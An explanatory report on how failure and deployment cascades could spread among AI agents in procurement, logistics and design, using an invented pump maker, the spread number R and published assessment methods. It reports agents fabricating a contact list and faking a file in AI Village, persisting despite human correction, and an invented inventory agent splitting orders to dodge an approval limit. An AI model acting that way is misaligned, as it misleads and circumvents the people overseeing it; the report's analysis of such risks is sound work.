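# Coordinated deployment of AI agents across economic sectors: what a cascade would require and how to assess it in advance

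## What a multi-agent cascade is

Companies have begun to let AI agents buy supplies, plan transport and design products. If many companies did this at once, and one agent's output became the next one's input, an event in one place could cause similar events elsewhere, and those could cause more. This is roughly what people mean by a multi-agent cascade. The event might be welcome, as when a manufacturer's successful deployment leads its suppliers to deploy agents too, or it might be a mistake that the next agent treats as fact. Regulators, company boards and others who judge beforehand whether such a chain is plausible need to know which kind they are judging, because evidence for one is of little use in assessing the other.

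### Agents and the work in question

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe the mechanism as a loop. A language model plans a step, the software around the model carries it out (for example, by querying a database, running code or sending a message), and the result goes back to the model as input for the next plan. They count a system as an agent only if it has this loop. A chatbot that answers a question about freight rates is therefore not an agent, but a system would be one if it looked up the rates, found that the cheap carrier had no space on Friday, tried another carrier and booked it.

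A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not one owner runs them all. Reid and colleagues point out that agents can affect each other by reading and writing the same files, so two agents that never exchange a message still form a multi-agent system if one relies on a stock list that the other keeps. Some definitions are narrower. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), for example, expects each agent to recognise when it should hand control back to a human. The wider definition is safer here because the narrower one would leave out the badly built agents that an assessor worries about.

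It is easiest to see what the agents would do by looking at one company. The example here is an invented company, with invented figures, that makes industrial pumps. It takes 52 weeks to bring a new product from first sketch to a working pump at the customer's site, and the steps run one after another.

| Step (invented case) | Weeks | Are agents under consideration? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | Yes |
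| Sourcing | 8 | Yes, for procurement |
| Tooling and fabrication | 20 | No |
| Certification | 8 | No |
| Shipping and installation | 4 | Yes, for logistics |
| Total | 52 | |

Designers decide the pump's dimensions and materials, the pressure it must withstand, and which parts the company makes and which it buys. Procurement buyers decide who supplies the bought parts, how many to order, at what price, and when they should arrive. Logistics planners decide how the goods travel, which route they take, and where to store stock along the way.

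These people constrain one another's decisions, because the design determines which parts to buy, the purchase determines what must be shipped, and the limits on delivery constrain the next design. Suppose a designer picks a casing in a corrosion-resistant steel that only two foundries can cast at that size. That choice settles most of the purchase order. The buyer picks the cheaper foundry, which is overseas, so a heavy casting has to be shipped across an ocean. The planner then discovers that the assembled pump is too heavy for the lifting gear at most customers' sites, so the next model has to come apart into two pieces. An agent in any one of these jobs would therefore affect the other two, whether or not anybody planned a connected system.

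### Two kinds of cascade

A deployment cascade happens when successful use of agents in one sector causes further deployment and faster output in others. For example, the pump maker's design agent might work so well that drawings arrive faster than the buyers can send out requests for quotes, so the company deploys an agent for procurement. The foundry then receives dozens of requests and, to keep the account, deploys an agent to price them. Deployment has then spread to another firm in a different industry.

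*The Platform*, an essay on how AI could expand people's capacity to carry out large projects, makes the general argument behind this story. It treats design, development, production, deployment and adaptation as one workflow and argues that AI could speed up every stage. It adds that production systems are also products of this workflow. If that is right, faster design of machine tools would eventually speed up production for whoever buys them. But the essay says that its "AI can" is shorthand for what AI can eventually do, and it includes no measurements of actual firms. Its argument makes a deployment cascade conceivable but doesn't establish whether one would get past the bottlenecks, the steps that limit total output however fast the others become.

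A failure cascade is a process in which one faulty decision or shock causes further faults in other agents, firms or sectors. This can happen even when each agent acts sensibly on the information it has. For example, suppose the design agent records the wrong diameter for a shaft seal. The procurement agent accepts the figure, orders six hundred useless seals and cancels the standing order for the right ones. The logistics agent sees the cancellation and gives up the truck space, which was also used to ship bearings for a different product.

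Something like this has happened on a small scale. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on models from several companies share files and a group chat. Four of the agents were organising an event in 2025 when one, running OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a plausible name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days while humans kept telling them there was nothing to find. No money was at stake and the safeguards were weak, so the episode can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in commercial systems. It shows that a fault can pass between agents through a shared file, without one agent messaging another.

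A cascade between companies can start with a mundane fault. Reid and colleagues construct an example in which an order form for coffee gives the quantity as 18 and the delivery date as 03-07-2026. One company's agent reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, and the other's reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. This single fault becomes a cascade if somebody's staffing, storage or next order then depends on the wrong reading.

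The term "multi-agent cascade" has no settled definition. Infrastructure engineers had a fairly clear notion of cascading failure before language models existed. Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche (2008), in *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures*, apply the term when a failure in one infrastructure causes components of a second to fail. Work on AI agents has since used the word in several ways. For Reid and colleagues, a cascading reliability failure begins when one agent accepts another's wrong output as valid. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) sets a much higher bar for the end state it calls false consensus, in which adoption of a single false claim across the agents passes a set threshold and stays there for several rounds. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), the cascade is the chain of agents itself, usually two or three of them, so a run in which a later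 agent repairs the error is also a cascade. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) counts even a stage whose output the software cannot parse, and cautions that its cascade rate does not estimate how often deployed systems fail. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) warns of a "cascade effect" without any faulty agent, in which millions of agents each do what their owners intended and jointly produce something like a flash crash, the sudden market collapse that automated traders can cause by reacting to one another.

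Readers cannot compare a "cascade rate" from one of these works with a rate from another. The definition of a failure cascade above includes shocks as well as faulty decisions so that it covers the flash-crash case. All of these uses of "cascade" concern things going wrong, so the deployment cascade has no established name.

This report keeps the two meanings separate because they need different evidence. Showing a deployment cascade would require contracts and production figures, over months or years, indicating that the foundry deployed its agent because the pump maker's had succeeded, and that the foundry's output then rose. Assessing a failure cascade requires knowing how many other agents act on a fault and how long it lasts before someone corrects it, which a few hours of logs may show. A company could easily have one kind of cascade without the other, but they are connected because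 each new deployment can add a path along which faults may travel.

### The spread number

In both kinds of cascade, the spread number R is the average number of further events that one event directly causes. The events are faults in a failure cascade and deployments in a deployment cascade.

Epidemiologists worked out the consequences long ago. *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface*, a paper on diseases that pass from animals to people, gives the derivation. One case causes R cases on average. Each of those causes R more, which makes R² in the next generation, then R³, and so on. The expected total, with the original case included, is

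1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), provided that R is below 1.

To check it, call the sum S. Multiplying S by R gives the same series without its first term, 1, so S − RS = 1, and S = 1/(1 − R). At R = 0.5, one event leads to 2 events in total, counting itself. At R = 0.9 it leads to 10, and at R = 0.95 to 20. When R is close to 1, a small error in estimating R makes a very large difference to the forecast.

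When R is above 1, the sum has no finite value, and the process can grow until there are no more firms to reach or people notice and intervene. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the chance that an infection with R above 1 dies out anyway as 1/Rⁿ, where n is the number of initial cases. With R = 2, that chance is one half for a single starting case and one eighth for three, though the exact chance depends on how unevenly cases infect others. A failure that died out once is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

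The outcomes are also lopsided, which the average doesn't show. Laprie and colleagues mention models of power-grid failures in which the number of further failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events. If faults among agents behaved that way, at R = 0.9 about 41% of starting faults would cause no others, although the average total is ten. Long chains raise the average, and a company that has seen only a handful of faults may not have seen one of these chains.

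For AI agents, R has two parts that can be reduced separately. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models misbehaviour among agents as an epidemic, writes it as R = d × q, where d is the number of hand-offs an agent makes while its fault lasts and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the fault. Suppose an agent passes on work twice an hour and its faults last two hours on average, so d is 4. If one recipient in five adopts the fault, R is 0.8, and a fault leads to 5 faults in all. Correcting faults in an average of one hour lowers R to 0.4 and the total to about 1.7. Halving q would have the same effect. The paper adds that repeated contacts, limited capacity and approval rules all shift the threshold, so R should be estimated for a particular deployment rather than read off a benchmark.

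Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, measured both parts in a small experiment. They connected six copies of one language model, grok-4.3, gave them 36 invented tasks with two possible answers, started an error in one copy and varied how many neighbours each copy had. With two, four and five neighbours, the first copy misled 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others on average. The share of exposed neighbours that adopted the error stayed at one third throughout, so the whole increase came from the extra links. On the 12 tasks that they followed to the end, the error reached 20% of the other five copies in the sparsest network and 33% in both of the denser ones. One third of five is 1.67, which means that in the fully connected network the error got about as far as the first round would take it, even with R above 1. Everybody had already heard it.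 Six copies of one model tell us nothing about the value of R in a supply chain, but the experiment does show why R belongs to the whole arrangement and not to the model alone. (Where different kinds of agent pass on faults at different rates, a single R is no longer enough.)

### Spread and common cause

R counts only events that other events cause. Many faults can also appear together when something the agents share breaks, such as a model, a cloud service or a data feed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has to consider backup systems in nuclear plants, calls these common-cause failures and defines them as multiple component failures from shared root causes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the propagation of errors separately from the correlated failures of agents that are too alike.

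Confusing the two can make an estimate of R badly wrong. If a hundred firms' procurement agents run on the same model, a bad update could make them all misread a supplier's form on the same morning. Someone who took the earliest report as the origin and the other 99 as its consequences would conclude that R is very large. But no agent passed the fault to another, so R is zero. Cutting the links between the firms would not have helped, though using a mixture of models might have spared some of them. How many is uncertain, because different models can make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A mixture doesn't reliably stop spread either, since the agents that hunted for the imaginary contact list ran on models from different companies.

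Separate deployments can have a common cause. If a price cut leads both the pump maker and the foundry to buy agents within a month, neither deployment caused the other, and the two purchases are not evidence of a deployment cascade.

Engineers disagree slightly about the boundary between common-cause and cascading failures. The car industry's safety standard, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, defines common-cause failures as dependent failures that are not cascading. Laprie and colleagues note that a common-cause failure can set off a cascade. Both are true if we classify each fault separately rather than the whole episode. If the bad update hits 100 firms and each fault then spreads with R = 0.5, the expected total is 200 faults, half from the common cause and half from spread.

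A fault can also make a separate fault worse. Laprie and colleagues cite the North American blackout of August 2003, when failed monitoring software kept operators from containing a power-line incident before it spread. In terms of R, losing the monitoring raised d because faults lasted longer. The failure of an agent that checks other agents' work would have the same effect.

It can be hard to tell which of these happened, even when the event is conspicuous. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the providers had identified no common cause, and left open whether the overlap was coincidence or the result of an unseen shared dependency. The outage could conceivably also have spread from one service to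 another, if users shut out of the first had moved to the next and overloaded it, but nobody has shown that they did.

Timing helps distinguish faults that spread from faults with a common cause. Faults that spread appear in order along the links, with a delay at each hand-off, and miss firms that have no dealings with the others. When faults have a common cause, they appear at about the same time, including in firms that have never traded with each other. If the pump maker's three agents all ran on one model and all went wrong on the same day, it would help to know when each fault occurred and whether the second and third agents had received anything from the first by then.

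## Stating a cascade claim so that it can be tested

Cascade claims are often too vague to test. Suppose a consultant tells the pump maker's board that agents will together transform manufacturing, and the company's risk officer replies that they will break it. Neither has named any firms or given a date, so ten years from now each could point to some event and claim to have been right.

A testable cascade claim includes the sectors involved, the first event, how it spreads, the size of the result, the time period, and an observation that would refute the claim. It helps to settle that observation early, because doing so requires deciding most of the other details.

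### Two claims about pumps

The consultant's claim might become this (the figures are invented, as before):

> If five of the country's ten largest pump makers let agents write and send their requests for quotes by the end of 2027, this will lead at least 15 of the 40 foundries that supply them to deploy agents within 18 months. Those deployments will lead at least 20 of the foundries' own suppliers to deploy agents within another 18 months. By then, the median time from request to delivered casting will have fallen by a fifth.

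Five deployments cause 15 more, so R is 3 in the first round, and those 15 cause 20 more, so R is about 1.3 in the second. The claim has to include the second round because large customers can often push their suppliers into buying something, so the first round alone wouldn't show that the process can continue without those customers.

The claim is false if only eight foundries deploy agents, or if all 15 do and castings still take as long as before. The evidence for it is weaker if foundries that sell nothing to pump makers adopt agents just as quickly, because a common cause such as cheaper software would then be the more likely explanation. If the five pump makers never deploy their agents, the claim has not been tested.

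The risk officer's claim might become:

> If a pump maker's design, procurement and logistics agents can act without approval, at least 1% of the wrong dimensions the design agent records will each cause wrong orders, cancellations or bookings at three or more other firms within five working days.

The company could test this by planting wrong dimensions in a copy of its system, with stand-ins for the other firms' agents. If the true rate were one in a hundred, there would be about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing no such chain in 300 independent trials. So 300 trials without a chain would be fairly strong evidence against the claim, if the copy behaves like the real system. The threshold, here one in a hundred, should be the rate at which the board would do something differently, such as requiring a buyer's signature on every order.

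Published scenarios tend to include only some of these parts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. The procurement agent rush-orders materials for 105,000 units. The production agent then moves workers off other product lines, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions. The scenario includes a first event, a route and a rough size, but not how long the events took or how often such a misreading would get past the procurement agent. An assessor could base a good claim on this scenario, but because it is hypothetical, it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

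### The conditions for a cascade

Seven conditions come up repeatedly in arguments about cascades. They don't all apply to both kinds.

| Condition | Deployment cascade | Failure cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are competent at each step | Needed wherever agents take over the work | Needed only so far as owners must trust the agents enough to use them |
| Agents have authority to act without approval | Not strictly needed, but approvals slow everything down | Needed, unless people approve without checking |
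| Working links between agents | Needed where the gain comes from connecting them | Needed for spread, but not for a common cause |
| Agreement between the agents' owners | Needed between firms | Not needed beyond ordinary trade |
| Physical capacity | Needed for faster output | Not needed, and a shortage can make the damage worse |
| R above 1, or a common cause | R above 1 needed if the process is to sustain itself | Either can produce a large failure |
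| Spread faster than people can correct it | Not needed | Needed |

The entry on competence is there because nobody would let an agent that was bad at everything place orders. The dangerous agent is good enough to be given authority but still makes occasional mistakes that its owner doesn't expect. Reid and colleagues describe language models as having a "spiky" capability profile, meaning that a model can do very well at a hard task and badly at an easier, related one. Their forecasting agent picked up subtle demand patterns and then misread a chart. Better agents could therefore make failure cascades more likely for a while, if owners extend authority faster than the remaining mistakes disappear.

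Authority is also less clear-cut than it looks. A pump maker that requires a buyer to sign every order can still place an order with the wrong diameter if she signs sixty a day without opening the drawings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that an AI system with no direct access to tools can still affect the world through people who act on its output.

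Whether a failure claim needs R above 1 depends on the number of failures claimed. At R = 0.9, the average total is ten wrong orders, which could ruin a small company if the orders are for large castings. The risk officer's claim mentions only three other firms, so it could be true with R well below 1. In a deployment cascade, a common cause such as a price cut cannot replace R, because nothing keeps deployment going once the effect of the price cut wears off.

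The condition about speed depends on whether people can correct a fault before somebody does something costly to reverse. Suppose that a wrong order passes from the pump maker's agent to the foundry's within an hour, while the buyer reviews orders each morning. The order can easily reach the foundry before the buyer sees it, but the foundry won't pour metal for another two weeks, and until then the pump maker can cancel for a small fee. Comparing only the speed of the order with the frequency of review would overstate the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the interval between important changes in AI capability with the time that institutions need to respond. They similarly caution that a slow response doesn't prove that safeguards are inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. A spending limit, for example, stops an oversized order however fast the agent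 places it.

### Four ways to build a scenario

The conditions don't tell an assessor which first events and routes to consider. Four published methods can help with that.

| Method | What the assessor asks | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues, February 2025 | Do the agents share a goal? Do we want them to cooperate? Which of seven risk factors are present? | A list of possible failures, with directions for research |
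| Reid and colleagues, July 2025 | Which of four standard arrangements does the system resemble? Which of six failure modes might it show? | Tests, and estimates of how likely each failure is |
| Darius and colleagues, December 2025 | Who acts on whom, in what order, and where do results feed back? | A structure diagram and a process diagram |
| Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026 | What starts the harm? How does it spread? Which barriers must fail, and why can't people recover? | A chain of claims that each need their own evidence |

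Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when the pump maker's procurement agent cancels an order just after its logistics agent has booked a truck for it. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. For example, the pump maker's agent and the foundry's might deadlock over a delivery date. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between the pricing agents of two foundries that ought to compete.

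Seven risk factors can lead to any of these. They are information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquiring goals or abilities that none of its members has) and multi-agent security. The taxonomy is useful for extending a list of failures beyond the ones people have already thought of.

The wrong seal diameter fits awkwardly into Hammond and colleagues' classification, since the pump maker's agents shared a goal and cooperated too smoothly. They acknowledge that some risks come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than their objectives. The seal case would come under network effects, where they list error propagation, though they say their factors may overlap and may not be exhaustive. Their report leaves out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems, so it is little help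 with a deployment cascade.

The diagrams of Darius and colleagues are useful because they show how one event leads to another, which a list of failures doesn't. Their structure diagrams use different symbols for deterministic software, probabilistic agents and humans, and different lines for passing on information, communicating, and coordinating through a change in the environment. In their process diagrams, solid arrows show the order of events and dashed arrows show feedback.

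The worked example concerns electricity trading. A favourable weather forecast leads some trading agents to buy, and the price rises slightly. Other traders buy because the price is rising, the trade press reports the rise, and the report prompts more buying. These steps form a loop, which is easy to miss in a list, where they seem to end, but obvious in a diagram with a dashed arrow from the press back to the first signal.

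A feedback loop could also form in the pump industry. Suppose procurement agents pick up a rumour that castings will be scarce and order early. The foundries become busy and quote longer delivery times, which the agents treat as confirmation of the rumour, so they order more. The assessor should then look for anything that damps the loop. In the typology that Darius and colleagues use, a system with only reinforcing feedback is unstable, while one that also has inhibiting feedback can settle down. A foundry would add inhibiting feedback if it required a deposit on every order. But the diagrams have no formal semantics, so nobody can use them to calculate whether the deposit is large enough. They can be used for both kinds of cascade, since the notation covers intended and unintended effects.

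The 2025 method of Reid and colleagues is the most practical for a company examining its own agents. It assumes that one organisation controls how all the agents are set up. The assessor first matches the system to one of four arrangements: a single agent, an orchestrator that divides work among specialists, a swarm that works jointly on one problem, or a "task force" in which each agent keeps its own continuing job. The pump maker's three agents are a task force. The six failure modes are then:

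- errors that pass from agent to agent
- misunderstood messages
- weaknesses shared by similar models
- conformity, where agents reinforce one another's mistakes
- wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do
- goals that pull against each other

One of their invented examples of clashing goals is relevant to the condition about authority. A retailer's inventory agent is meant to keep shelves full, while its cash-flow agent is meant to reduce the money tied up in stock. The cash-flow agent starts requiring the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000. The inventory agent responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999, so an assessor who had counted the approval rule as a barrier would have been wrong.

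The company then tests for these failures in stages, from simulation to monitored deployment. The tests provide estimates of how likely the failures are but not how severe they would be. Reid and colleagues leave severity to each organisation because it depends so much on the setting. The method also doesn't extend beyond the company. The pump maker has no control over the foundry's agents, so the consultant's claim and much of the risk officer's are outside the method's scope.

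Sienicki and Sienicki study much larger disasters: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. Their analysis is conceptual. They say it isn't a standard engineering failure-mode analysis, and they don't score how often a failure occurs or how easily people would detect it. But their main rule, that evidence for one step in a chain isn't evidence for the others, applies at any scale.

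To apply the rule to this claim, the risk officer has to find out how often the design agent records a wrong dimension and, separately, whether the procurement agent checks dimensions against the supplier's catalogue. The officer then has to explain why each barrier would fail, including the spending limit, a query from the supplier's sales staff and the inspection of incoming goods. Finally, the officer has to explain why the company couldn't recover by cancelling the order or using the right seals from stock. Barriers that share a model or a data source may fail together, so counting them isn't enough. If a checking agent reads the same wrong drawing as the procurement agent, its approval adds almost no protection.

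An assessor with time for only one method should probably choose this one, because it is too easy to describe how a fault might spread and forget the people and rules already in place that could stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki didn't design the method for deployment cascades, but it works for them with some adjustment. The starting event becomes the first successful deployment, and the barriers become whatever might stop the next firm from following. Instead of explaining why recovery would fail, the consultant would have to explain why firms wouldn't abandon their agents after a disappointing year.

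### Multiplying the conditions

A reader might assign a probability to each of the seven conditions and multiply them. If each probability is 0.7, the product is 0.7⁷, or about 8%, which may reassure someone who initially thought a cascade was likely.

That figure is right only if the conditions are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. Progress that makes agents better at design will probably make them better at procurement, and owners will give more authority to agents that work well. Suppose there is an even chance that agents improve quickly, in which case each condition has a probability of 0.9, and an even chance that they stall, in which case each has a probability of 0.5. Each condition still has an overall probability of 0.7. But the chance that all seven hold is now

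½ × 0.9⁷ + ½ × 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.24,

or three times the original figure.

Dependence between conditions can also lower the probability that they all hold. Owners who grant their agents broad authority may watch them more closely and catch faults sooner. Suppose the other six conditions are independent, but once they all hold, the chance that faults spread faster than they are corrected is 0.3 instead of 0.7. The result is 0.7⁶ × 0.3, or about 3.5%. If we know only that each of seven conditions has a probability of 0.7, the chance that all of them hold could be anything from zero to 70%. It is 70% if they always hold or fail together, and zero if in every case at least one fails.

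Even if the conditions are independent, their product is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each one. Few people could defend choosing 0.7 over 0.6 or 0.8, yet using 0.6 for every condition gives 3% and using 0.8 gives 21%.

The seven-way product is also the wrong calculation for a failure cascade, which doesn't need competence at every step, a special agreement between owners or spare physical capacity. It needs only the other four conditions: authority, links, R above 1 and slow correction. At 0.7 each, the chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If the claim is only that twenty firms will place wrong orders in the same week, a common cause could also produce that result without any links, given authority and slow correction. The chance that those three conditions hold is 0.7³, or 34%. These two routes to failure overlap, so we can't simply add their probabilities, but if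 the five separate conditions are independent, the chance that at least one route is open is about 42%. The seven-way product gave 8% with the same 0.7 for each condition.

Sienicki and Sienicki object, for a related reason, to multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access to get a risk score. A zero for any factor makes the whole score zero, which is justified only if that factor is necessary on the route in question. A pump maker that forbids any connection between its agents and the foundry's would score zero for links, but a wrong diameter could still reach the foundry by email, and a person could type it in.

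Multiplying probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on those before it. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the probability of a permanent loss given that catastrophe, then add a separate term for permanent losses that happen without one. An assessor of the pump industry could likewise estimate how likely foundries are to accept orders from agents, given that the pump makers' agents are already competent and authorised, and then estimate the other routes separately. Conditional probabilities are harder to estimate, and assessors need some discipline not to use the unconditional figure instead.

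A route can't be more likely than its least likely condition, however the conditions depend on one another. Suppose that delivery times for castings can't fall by a fifth unless foundries install new furnaces, and that there is a 10% chance they will do so within three years. Then the consultant's claim has at most a 10% chance of being true, however good the agents become. It therefore makes sense to look for the least likely condition before spending much effort on whether another has a probability of 0.7 or 0.8.

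## Finding out how far agents already act in procurement, logistics and design

The consultant's claim about the pump industry starts with five firms letting agents write and send requests for quotes. How large a step that would be depends on what agents already do at such firms. The share of firms "using AI" is a poor guide to this, because a pump maker counts as a user if one salesman drafts emails with a chatbot.

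An assessor should count the decisions that agents carry out without a person's approval, and add up the value of those decisions. The assessor should also count the cases in which one firm's agent acts on what another firm's agent has sent.

### A ladder of authority

The table sorts one month of the pump maker's orders by how much authority its procurement agent had over them. The figures are invented.

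| Authority | How the agent handles an order | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | It recommends a supplier, and a buyer places the order | 300 | $6.0m |
| Action after approval | It prepares the order and sends it once a buyer agrees | 500 | $3.1m |
| Action within limits | It sends any order below $2,000 to an approved supplier, and a buyer checks a sample afterwards | 1,200 | $0.9m |
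| Action without review | It sends whatever order it thinks right, and nobody looks unless something goes wrong | 0 | $0 |

The agent acts alone on 60% of orders, but those orders account for only 9% of spending. The two figures would give a board very different impressions, though both are correct. The share of spending can also understate the risk, because a $4 seal of the wrong diameter can hold up a $40,000 pump. It therefore helps to record what each kind of order could delay or spoil as well as what it costs.

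Neither a firm nor an agent has a single place on this ladder. The pump maker's agent advises on castings but buys bolts on its own. Buyers may sign orders without checking them, so the assessor should ask for approval times and rejection rates as well as the written policy.

*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) uses a different scale, with three stages. In the assisted stage, software drafts and flags but sends nothing to outsiders. In the semi-autonomous stage, it can accept pre-approved clauses or adjust prices within set limits, while people keep the critical decisions. In the fully autonomous stage, it handles a negotiation from end to end, but still "within guardrails". Most of what the paper calls fully autonomous is therefore action within limits on the ladder above, and readers who take the phrase to mean "without limits" would overestimate how far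 companies have gone.

### Supplier negotiations

Walmart's use of a chatbot to negotiate with its smaller suppliers is among the better documented cases. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* draws on three years of research at dozens of organisations, with figures up to 2023. Before each negotiation, Walmart's managers and buyers choose the suppliers and decide which trade-offs the chatbot may offer, such as earlier payment in exchange for a discount. The chatbot then presents the options to a person at the supplier without the buyer present. Walmart first used it to renegotiate contracts with small suppliers in one country, then extended it to mid-sized suppliers and more countries. Savings averaged between 7% and 10%. According to Revilla and Saenz, Walmart also lets AI settle replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval.

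It is harder to tell how much money this involves. MIT Sloan Management Review puts Walmart International's automated negotiations at more than $7 billion of spending, but that total includes electronic auctions, in which suppliers bid against one another under rules that buyers wrote, with no need for an AI agent. The chatbot therefore negotiated at most that total, and perhaps far less.

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, uses a chatbot mostly to buy inland transport on routes with too little traffic for an auction. Maersk chooses a supplier for each region in advance, and the chatbot leads the negotiation when the company needs a truck. An assessor wants to know whether the chatbot acts on its own within limits or only after a person approves, and the two accounts differ on this. MIT Sloan Management Review describes buyers stepping back once such a tool is running, while Revilla and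 Saenz report that a human expert approves Maersk's final agreement. Both could be true, for different contracts or different years.

A smaller example shows why the count should include the value of the decisions. Revilla and Saenz report that the chip company Advanced Micro Devices uses software to autonomously mark up legal contracts, such as non-disclosure agreements. The software could make a great many decisions without committing the company to buy anything.

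The older negotiating chatbots may not be agents at all. MIT Sloan Management Review says that these tools produce deterministic outcomes, which rules out surprises. Software that works through a fixed list of trade-offs won't invent a contact list, as the agents in AI Village did. Walmart's experience shows how much authority a large company will give to predictable software, which may be much more than it would give to a language model. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now run AI negotiators at scale and that the terms are binding. The fact that the terms are binding doesn't show how large the deals are or who set the limits.

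### Freight, customs and invoices

The logistics figures here come from the press releases of one company, the American freight broker C.H. Robinson, and these are also advertisements. In January 2026, it announced agents that handle missed pickups for shared trucks, each of which may carry freight from up to 20 shippers (C.H. Robinson, 2026). When a truck fails to collect a load, one agent phones the carrier to find out why, and another decides what to do next. The company says the agents automated 95% of its checks on missed pickups, saved over 350 hours of manual work a day and cut unnecessary return trips by 42%. These results are useful if they are accurate, but they don't include an error rate or show whether a person reviews the second agent's decisions before they take effect.

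C.H. Robinson's more elaborate system prices sea and air freight. By October 2026, the company had used it to send more than 80,000 quotes to over 3,600 customers. Each quote took two or three minutes, whereas an ocean quote had previously taken two or three days. One agent works out which of Shanghai's two ports a customer means. Another checks the terminals' websites every day and watches incoming emails for changes in fees. A third can suggest a port and an inland route if the customer hasn't named a port, and a fourth chooses where to consolidate small loads.

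The verbs in such an announcement can show whether an agent is advising or acting. In this release, agents suggest a port, which may only be advice, but they also choose a consolidation centre, which is an action. The release says the technology doesn't sacrifice human oversight, but an assessor would need to know which of these choices a person can still stop.

C.H. Robinson's agents have begun to take on work with more direct consequences than quoting. In August 2026 the company introduced a group of agents for ocean booking requests in China, which it plans to extend worldwide in early 2027. A wrong booking can leave a customer's cargo on the quay, whereas a wrong quote may lose the broker some money. In American customs work, an agent extracts data from more than four dozen types of document, while the surrounding software automatically requests missing papers and sends invoices.

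C.H. Robinson had just over 30 agents in 2025, and slides it presented in May 2026 refer to "hundreds", but the count depends heavily on how engineers divide up the software. One agent prices five kinds of trucking shipment, while a single ocean shipment can require more than a dozen agents. Splitting one agent into twelve would add eleven to the count without giving the software any more authority. The new hand-offs between those twelve may affect how errors spread, but they would all be inside one company.

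### Design

Walmart (2025) says that its Trend-to-Product tool shortens the usual production timeline for its fashion lines by as much as 18 weeks. That is the maximum reduction, not the typical one, and the figure doesn't show who approves a garment. Pumps and computer chips need separate evidence, because their design mistakes can be far more expensive to correct than those in clothing.

The ladder needs care when applied to design, because a design has no effect until somebody makes or buys something based on it. The key decision is the release, when a drawing goes to the buyers or the factory. In chip design, this happens when the finished layout goes to the manufacturer. If the pump maker's agent proposes ten casings and an engineer picks one, the agent is advising. If the agent can thin the wall of a casing in a drawing the company has already released, it is acting, and the procurement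 agent may order to the new dimensions within the hour. An assessor should therefore ask who can release a design and who can change it afterwards before asking how much of it the agent drew.

### The broad adoption figures

Surveys cover far more firms than case studies do, but they rarely include questions about agents' authority. The best-known recent figures come from the consultancy McKinsey and the US Census Bureau. McKinsey's survey is *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports the Census Bureau's results. *The Future Of Procurement* (2026), by the consultancy AlixPartners, and a survey published by Zycus, which sells procurement software, cover procurement alone.

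| Share | Who answered | What they reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 595 people at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Their organisation is scaling AI agents in at least one function | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| 22% | US businesses with employees | The business used AI in any function in the past two weeks | Tran |
| About 5% | About 120 procurement leaders | AI is fully deployed across procurement | AlixPartners |
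| 6% | 240 senior procurement leaders | AI agents already negotiate purchases for them | Zycus |

These figures can't be combined. Multiplying the Census Bureau's 22% by McKinsey's 40% doesn't give the share of American firms that are scaling agents, because the 40% is a share of all McKinsey's respondents at large organisations, not of firms that use AI, and those respondents work all over the world. Subtracting the 5% from the 40% doesn't show how far procurement lags behind, because the 40% is for agents in any function and the 5% is for any kind of AI throughout one department.

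The McKinsey question defines agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", regardless of what their owners let them do. A company whose agents wait for a signature at every step could therefore truthfully answer that it was scaling agents. The 40% is up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Large firms are clearly doing more with agents, but how much authority they have given them is unknown.

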